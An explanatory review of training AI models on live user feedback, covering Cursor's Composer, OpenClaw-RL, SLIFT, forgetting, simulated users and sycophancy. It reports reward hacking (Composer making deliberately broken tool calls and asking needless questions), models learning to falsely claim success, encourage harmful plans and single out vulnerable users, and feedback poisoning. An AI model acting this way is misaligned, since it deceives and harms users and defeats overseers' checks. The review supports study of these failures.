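The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. The rewards are still so noisy that each update needs a large batch of data, so the method suits products with very many users. Most users currently react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to become rarer as models take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

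Cursor reports the following changes for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Model's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, and it gives no sample sizes or margins of error. With so many users, even a 2% change could be statistically reliable, but outsiders can't check. The first two metrics are probably close to what the reward measures, so they suggest that training achieved its target but don't show that the code had fewer bugs. Shorter waits may also have reduced complaints.

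### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in this loop. One involved tool calls, the structured requests with which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

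The behaviour in a discarded example can still become more likely, because a model's probabilities have to add up to 1. When a valid attempt failed, training made similar attempts less likely, so other actions had to become more likely. Broken calls could be among them, since they were never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor couldn't penalise all questions, since asking one is the right response to an ambiguous request. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

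The simplified Tab reward also gives 0 for doing nothing. That works for Tab because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none. A Composer user has asked for work, so avoiding it fails the user, and the reward did not account for that.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it harder to get away with. The model can exploit any weakness in how the system collects data or calculates rewards. A model that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will be less forgiving. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

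The argument depends on that condition, which did not hold in either case. Users may well have found the extra questions annoying, but the reward didn't reflect this, and staff caught the problem through monitoring. Users also can't object to faults they don't notice, such as a security hole in code that otherwise works. And they may reward behaviour that is bad for them, as they did with a flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

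### OpenClaw-RL

Cursor's loop, as published, turns users' reactions into rewards, which loses most of what the users wrote. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to keep more of it in *OpenClaw-RL*, a system for updating OpenClaw, an assistant that carries out tasks on a user's computer. The system learns from whatever follows the model's action, such as a reply, an error message or a test result. A judge model reads the action and what followed, and extracts up to two signals.

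The *evaluative* signal is a score of +1, −1 or 0 for whether the action succeeded. The judge votes several times and the system takes the majority. The *directive* signal is a short hint about what the model should have done, which the judge writes only if the reply contains a usable correction. For example, "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score, while "You should have checked the file first" also produces a hint.

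The system learns from hints by self-distillation, as in the work of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the teacher gets the hint instead of the user's actual reply. The loss for each token i adds the two signals together:

$$\text{loss}_i=w_V V_i+w_H H_i$$

V is the loss from group relative policy optimisation, a variant of PPO, with the votes as rewards. H is the self-distillation loss from the hints. The weights w_V and w_H are both normally 1.

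A poor hint can make training unstable, because the teacher may favour words that the model would almost never write. The system therefore considers several hints and picks the one for which the teacher's most likely tokens overlap most with the model's own. It also caps the size of the gap between the two log-probabilities. With the cap of 1 used for personal assistants, the words "and" and "budget" in the earlier self-distillation example would both have a gap of −1, instead of −1.39 and −3.40. In a separate experiment on using tools, answers kept getting longer during training. By the end, the length limit cut off 50% of answers without the cap and 20% with it.

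Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted marking comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". Their opening messages didn't mention these preferences. The table shows the average number of sessions before the model's first response satisfied the user three times in a row.

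| Method | Three users sharing a model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memories) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memories) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The combination worked better than either signal alone, but when each user had a separate model, it only matched the memory systems. Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing a model helped because the three users' goals were related. It may also have helped that the system trained after every 16 examples, since three users produce examples faster than one. The users also wanted different things for different jobs, so their preferences never conflicted. If two people wanted opposite styles of status email, a shared model would need a way to identify which of them was asking.

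The choice of hints made a large difference. In a test with a bigger model, votes alone took 15.8 sessions, votes with randomly selected hints took 16.1, and votes with carefully selected hints took 12.5. Cursor describes a similar use of hints for its later model Composer 2.5. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the system inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and trains the model towards the predictions it makes with the reminder. In that example, though, the correction comes from an error message rather than a user.

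### Corrections for everyone and refinements for some

A shared model also needs a way to stop one person's preference from becoming everybody's default. Li and colleagues sorted feedback into necessary corrections, optional refinements and unusable remarks, and built a system, SLIFT, that treats each kind differently. It keeps the original model fixed and trains two low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights.

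The *generalist* adapter learns only from necessary corrections, such as "you left out the delay". Its loss at each token is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\|\,p_H)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\|\,p_B)$$

where p_G is the generalist's prediction, p_H is the original model's prediction with the correction in its prompt, and p_B is the original model's prediction without it. The second term discourages changes that the correction doesn't call for.

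The *specialist* adapter learns from optional refinements. It reads the request and the generalist's draft, then either leaves the draft alone or writes an instruction such as "remove the budget", which the generalist carries out. Unusable remarks enter training only as examples of when to leave a draft alone.

On MemoryBench, a test with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 49.2 to 55.9 and that of Ministral3-14B from 49.8 to 53.2. Self-distillation on users' whole replies gave 49.6 for Qwen and 48.7 for Ministral. When Li and colleagues sent both kinds of feedback through Ministral's generalist, its score fell from 53.2 to 51.1, which supports keeping the two kinds separate.

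The specialist also needs training examples in which it should leave the draft alone. Without them, Ministral's score for following precise instructions on IFEval dropped from 69.7 to 57.6. That experiment used real feedback from WildChat users, which helped less than simulated feedback did. The full system raised the original model's IFEval score by about 4 points, but its win rate on new requests from real users by only about 1 point.

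Li and colleagues also briefly tested repeated updating. The model learned first from old logs and then from simulated reactions to its own new answers. It improved both times, but two rounds are too few to show whether it would stay stable for months. The specialist also doesn't distinguish between users, so if it learns from one person to remove budgets from status emails, it may remove them from other people's too.

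### When nightly learning makes a model worse

Kongsilp, whose simulated shoppers sometimes thanked the model even when it failed, followed some of the small shopping models for much longer. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The table shows average scores out of 100 on separate test tasks. Before training, the models scored about 13.

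| Judge | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true result | 62 | 63 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |

The models that judged themselves did not recover when given more time. In five year-long runs with access to users' reactions, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended at 5. A single run trained on true results ended the year at 61. Kongsilp also tried adapters designed to protect earlier learning, but scores still fell from 46–53 on day 7 to 26–38 on day 14.

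Early mistakes were especially damaging. In 20 runs, a separate model decided from users' reactions which attempts to train on. Seven runs trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of them ended with scores of 0 to 3. Only one of the other thirteen finished below 28, and in that run the separate model never accepted an attempt. The models had at most six examples on the first night, so one failure could be a large part of their training. Cursor's large batches would dilute a single mistake, but not one the system makes every time, such as discarding all broken tool calls.

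The shopping models mostly learned the simple skill of completing a purchase. They bought something in 19% of test tasks before training and 99% after two weeks of training on true results, but they hardly got better at choosing the right product. A model learning a subtler skill might not improve or collapse as quickly. The self-judging models also trained on second attempts at failed tasks, while the models trained on true results did not, so self-judging may not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

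Accurate feedback did not guarantee lasting improvement. The runs that waited for a clear verdict lost their gains over time. This may be because they trained on few failures, but they also trained on only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the runs trained on true results. Limiting a run trained on true results to two attempts a day would show whether the small number of attempts was the cause.

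Feedback can also be accurate but one-sided. In a customer-service test, models with 1.7 billion parameters trained only on conversations that had really succeeded. About three-quarters of these conversations involved airlines, because the models succeeded most often there. The models' success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which they never practised. Kongsilp ran this test only three times, but telecom scores also fell in all three runs with a smaller model.

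### Forgetting

The fall in telecom scores resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites older abilities. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting increases with how far an update moves the model, and that low-rank adapters move it less. It also found that when a model no longer gives the right answer, it may still assign that answer a higher probability than it did before learning the fact.

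*In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured forgetting by teaching a model four sets of 500 facts, one after another. After the last set, the model kept 31% of its recall of the first. The method limits how far the weights can move, and each update used up 17.5% of the remaining room for learning. At that rate, twelve updates use up 90% of the original room. Ordinary training has no fixed limit, but Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, find that repeated updates can also weaken the signals that a model learns from later. Researchers call this declining ability to learn plasticity loss.

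One common remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, which mixes old examples into new training. *CLaaS* (2026) does this with stored experience from a deployed model. It also cites a finding that larger language models forget more. But rehearsal depends on which examples the system keeps. Kongsilp's models rehearsed their most recent lessons every night, so the customer-service models mostly rehearsed airline conversations.

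Small losses can also build up unnoticed when a model is updated often. An update every five hours is about 1,750 a year. If each update removed 0.05% of the model's remaining ability at something the tests didn't cover well, 58% of that ability would be gone after a year. Comparing each new version only with the previous checkpoint would probably miss such a small change, so developers should also compare it with a fixed older version.

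### Changing the weights or storing a memory

A developer can avoid much of this risk by leaving the model's weights unchanged and storing what users want as text. The CIPHER method for learning from edits does this, as do Mem0 and Cognee. A note such as "no budget details in reports to the manager" takes effect immediately, applies to one user and can't damage the model's other skills. The user can also delete the note, which is simpler than finding and removing one person's preference from the weights.

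Memory adds work to each request, because the system must find the relevant notes and the model must read them. Li and colleagues found that retrieval and memory systems need more computation per request than SLIFT, which needs no more as past feedback accumulates. On MemoryBench, the four memory systems they tested also scored below the original model, at 43.0 to 47.5 for Qwen3-8B compared with 49.2 without memory.

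That result may not hold for personal preferences. MemoryBench tests whether feedback on some requests improves answers to others, which suits general corrections. The OpenClaw-RL experiment tested what individual users wanted, and memory did as well as training when each user had a separate model. A sensible division would put corrections that apply to everyone into the weights and keep personal preferences in memory. SLIFT's generalist does the first, but its specialist puts optional refinements into weights that all users share.

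### Practising on simulated users

Developers could also avoid experimenting on customers by training a model against simulated ones. Cursor already trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues say the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. They argue that any model of a user introduces errors that training on real users avoids.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, give evidence for this objection in *MIMESIS*. They had an agent based on GPT-5.5 help users with customer-service tasks. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people, but 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading language models played the users. These models are trained to be helpful assistants, so they tend to cooperate and explain themselves more clearly than people do. Smaller models without special training were too difficult as users, and lowered the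 agent's success rate by about 15 points.

Phan and colleagues address this problem by building a better simulator of users. They first trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to predict what the person says next in real conversations. They then taught the simulator to write a private thought before each message, using a dataset in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 awkward habits of real users, such as hiding what they care about, changing the requirements and refusing to clarify. The larger simulator scored 94.0 on a measure of how closely its behaviour matched that of real users, compared with 80.6 for the best general-purpose model.

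They then froze the simulator and used it to train agents. In one version, a coach model also read the simulator's private thoughts and wrote notes on how to improve each answer. Training gave more weight to words that these notes made more likely. The table shows average scores across eight sets of tasks with nine other simulated users.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Practice with GPT-5.5 as the user | 26.10 |
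| Practice with the new simulator | 29.54 |
| The same, with the coach's notes | 31.09 |

Both improvements appeared with all nine simulated users, so the agents hadn't just learned the quirks of the one they trained with. But Phan and colleagues didn't test the trained agents with real people. The private thoughts are also only a model's guesses at what a user might be thinking. For example, a simulated manager's assistant will object to the budget in a status email only if the scenario or the simulator's training data suggests that somebody might.

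Simulators do let developers catch problems before users encounter them, whereas Composer's broken tool calls and unnecessary questions arose while it was already serving customers. Cursor's objection also applies to much of the research on continuous learning, since OpenClaw-RL, Kongsilp's experiments and Li and colleagues' test of repeated updating all used simulated users. To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would need to train one copy of an agent against a simulator and another on live reactions, then have the same people use both without knowing which was which.

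## What goes wrong when users' reactions become the reward

A model that learns from its own use can raise its reward by serving people better, or by changing how they react without serving them better. Suppose an assistant tries to send the status email and the mail server rejects it. The user will be annoyed if the assistant reports the failure, but will thank it if it says the email was sent, so the false report earns the higher reward. Training then makes false reports more likely, whether users give their thanks with a thumbs-up or in words.

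*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on paid annotators' judgements can also teach a model to mislead them about factual and programming questions. But annotators are harder to fool than users, because they follow written instructions and developers can show them records that a user never sees. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. When users give the feedback, their messages have already revealed a lot about them to the model.

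### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In an experiment published in November 2024, Williams and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, and optimised it for the approval of simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit or plan | Encourage it |
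| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Training ran in rounds:

1. The model replies to users in situations drawn from a set of 128,000, all written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
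2. Another language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation updates the model from these marks.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding notice. The same kinds of behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

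Williams and colleagues also asked trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. The models almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even when the researchers made that as hard as possible to argue. A developer who checked only the stated reasons could therefore be misled.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Williams and colleagues first assumed, in all four settings, that every user rewards bad behaviour. That is plausible for the booking error, which users cannot see, but not for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. They therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that a model could win their approval by harmful means. The model received notes about the users, which implied that the gameable ones were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

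Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such a small share is enough because the model can tell these users from the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful reply raises the rating by 3 points with a gameable user and lowers it by 3 with anyone else. A model that couldn't tell users apart would lose 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 3 = 2.88 points on average by giving such replies. A model that can tell them apart gives harmful replies only to the gameable users, so it gains 3 points with each of them and loses nothing with the rest.

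The model could learn to identify gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests, half the users were gameable. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to treat people who liked red as gameable. When opening messages were identical, it had to learn from the conversation which users were gameable and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

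Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy mostly failed to detect the change. Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their own interests. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse on these tests than the original model, presumably because the test questions rarely contained the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

### Adding safety data and filtering

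Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix conventional safety data, based on annotators' comparisons, into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, with a list of principles, and with a harm score from 1 to 5, removing everything above 2. They also tried using the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best.

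In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often missed this subtler behaviour. In the status email example, an equivalent filter would remove "I've sent it" but let through "Does your manager really need this today?"

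The judge was much better at recognising harm in the therapy and political conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour there from the borderline replies that passed the filter. A filter also can't supply the missing information about the outcome. For a failed email or booking, developers could check the tool's record and base the reward on that instead of the user's reaction.

### What simulated users can show

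The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit flawed feedback through ordinary training, even if it behaved well at the start. It doesn't show how often this happens in real products. The booking tool failed every time. In the advice setting, simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions are unrealistic. Language models also played the users and did most of the measuring of harm.

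The 2% result partly answers this objection, because the argument holds even if only a small minority of users reward bad behaviour. But real users in that minority would probably be less consistent than simulated ones, and a model might need far more data to identify them. Repeating the therapy experiment with real people would be hard to justify ethically.

Later studies offer indirect evidence from real people's approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's Claude in conversations with "disempowerment potential", such as a risk of distorting the user's beliefs or decisions. When the risk was moderate or severe, the share of thumbs-up was higher than the average for all rated conversations. The study covers only users who gave a rating, and it doesn't show the effect of training on those ratings.

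In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta reported in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that people's general preference for agreement is weak. They used a language model to grade how far answers in three collections of human judgements agreed with the user. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

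| What the user claimed | Users of Chatbot Arena | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because the user was right. The last row is more worrying. When users of the public site made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, such as blaming a colleague unfairly, voters clearly favoured answers that agreed with it. Both groups of annotators were much closer to neutral. The collections also differ in their questions, instructions and answering models, so we can't attribute the gap entirely to who judged the answers.

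### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure with real users involved GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to the model on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

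OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made other changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can have this effect. In an invented example, the primary reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the total weight, the honest reply scores higher overall by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. At 40%, it scores lower by 0.2. OpenAI's account gives neither the real weights nor results for each change alone, so it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the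 thumbs reward.

The company's tests before release also missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A/B tests suggested that users liked the new model, but those tests also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they partly measured the same signal the model had been trained on. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

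This case is evidence against optimising momentary approval, whether people express it with a button or in words. It doesn't show that fixed forms are safer than natural feedback, because thumbs ratings are a fixed form, and people who enjoyed the flattery might equally have thanked the model for it.

### Delayed measures and separate checks

OpenAI said in its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Measuring satisfaction later helps when users have had time to discover a problem, such as learning the next day that the status email never arrived. It helps less when the fault stays hidden, or when flattery has changed what the user thinks. A company that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor does, also can't wait a month to find out whether each update was good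 for people.

OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would test for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously, sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release, and announce even small updates.

When a safety reward is added to the total, as in the weights example, enough approval can outweigh any fixed penalty for flattery. Approval can't override a rule that blocks a release after a failed test. But the rule only works if the test detects the problem, and GPT-4o-mini often failed to detect when the booking assistant discouraged people from booking.

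An automated judge can also introduce its own sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judging instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed with users inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played down those values. The effect is modest, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce it.

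### Why Meta stopped short of optimising reactions

Meta has since described problems with users' reactions in more detail. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. The team also built models to predict users' reactions, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable for direct optimisation in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

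- Users often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and gave it to the final answer. The predictors therefore favoured wordy answers over questions. (The reward for Cursor's Composer had the opposite fault and encouraged unnecessary questions.)
- Thumbs-up tended to come at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, so the predictors rewarded those.
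- Some types of conversation attracted a higher share of positive reactions than others. A predictor could score well by recognising the type without assessing the reply.
- The predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues now use predictions of whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help rank candidate answers. The model writes several answers to a message, and developers train it on the highest-ranked ones. This makes the model less likely to learn to exploit the predictors' weaknesses, because it can only learn from answers it could already write.

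Annotators' comparisons don't prevent over-optimisation either. Version 12 of Meta's model had a predicted win rate of 70.7% against its predecessor under a reward model based on user conversations, but only 43.7% under one based on internal conversations. In a week-long A/B test, use among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

Meta still treats engagement as the goal. Its annotators rank replies by how engaging they are, and the best versions increased the number of people using the characters by up to 8.8% and how much those people used them by up to 19.4%. These figures don't measure whether people were glad to have spent the extra time.

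### Engagement and what people endorse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, a study of social media by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), compares a website to a party host who sees that the crisps have gone and refills the bowl. Some guests wanted more, but others hoped the host would take the bowl away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and counts only the considered self's benefit. The user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each is worth v̄ on average while the considered self is interested, and consuming it means giving up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self wants one more item with probability p, which the researchers call the content's "moreishness".

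A visit has two phases. In the first, the user is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, with a net benefit of v̄ − W for each. Then the user has had enough, but impulse keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each costing W. The expected benefit S and session length T are therefore

$$E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

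If the benefit would be negative, the considered self stays away and both are zero. With v̄ set to 2 and W to 1, some examples are:

| Lasting interest (q) | Moreishness (p) | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A ten-item session can give the user a benefit of 10 or zero, and a platform can't tell which from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, meaning how strongly content tempts users to keep going, maximising engagement leaves the user with zero benefit. If the content is slightly more moreish than that, the user suddenly quits. If moreish content is also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. The platform in this model cares only about its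 users' welfare, so the harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

The same could happen with a chatbot. If an assistant ends every draft email with a tempting offer to do something else, more people will reply within ten minutes, but the replies don't show whether the offers were useful.

In the model, the considered self decides whether to visit again, so a delayed measure such as return visits is better evidence of benefit than session length. But a return visit indicates only that the benefit is above zero. For example, the user in the third row keeps coming back for a fifth of the benefit in the first row.

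Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap between behaviour and stated wishes on Twitter. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

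The ranking did slightly better than the plain list overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), but worse for political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, but the tweets it chose also expressed more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Engagement was a tolerable guide on average but a poor one for political tweets, much as the preference for agreement was strongest in particular kinds of conversation.

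Asking people what they want has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets by stated preference, anger and partisanship fell, largely because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards that side remained about as common. The study had only about 20 tweets per person to reorder, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also covered a single moment, so it doesn't show what people would want after months of a different ranking.

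### How a few users can corrupt a shared model

Even if most feedback is sound, a small group of users can change a model that everyone shares through the feedback they give. Williams and colleagues mention feedback poisoning, in which people give harmful replies positive feedback to encourage more of them.

The danger is greatest for rare topics. Suppose a product has a million conversations a day, users rate 1% of them, and one conversation in a thousand concerns a particular medicine. That leaves about ten ratings a day on that medicine, so 20 people acting together could outvote everyone else. A few enthusiasts who shared a mistaken belief would have the same effect, even without malice.

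The harm can also be hard to find. Williams and colleagues compare a badly personalised model to one with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. If people with a certain profile reward a behaviour, the model may learn to show it only to them, in which case average test scores will hardly change.

One response is to limit how much of the training data any one source can supply. Nie and colleagues cap each AI character at 3% of the selected conversations. Developers could cap each user's share in the same way, though someone with many accounts could get round the limit. They could also require several unconnected people to make the same correction before it affects the shared model. That would delay a correction when only one expert notices the error, so a program or specialist would need to check such cases separately.

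Keeping one person's preferences in a private memory prevents them from affecting other users, but the model may still agree too readily with that person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages in which users made doubtful claims. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without further training. A memory that says "no budget details in reports to the manager" seems harmless, but one that describes the user's opinions may make the model more likely to repeat them.

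Developers also need to look for behaviour that appears with only some users. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged replies to conversations like those used in training, because general tests may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Outside evaluators usually can't do this, since only the developer has those conversations.
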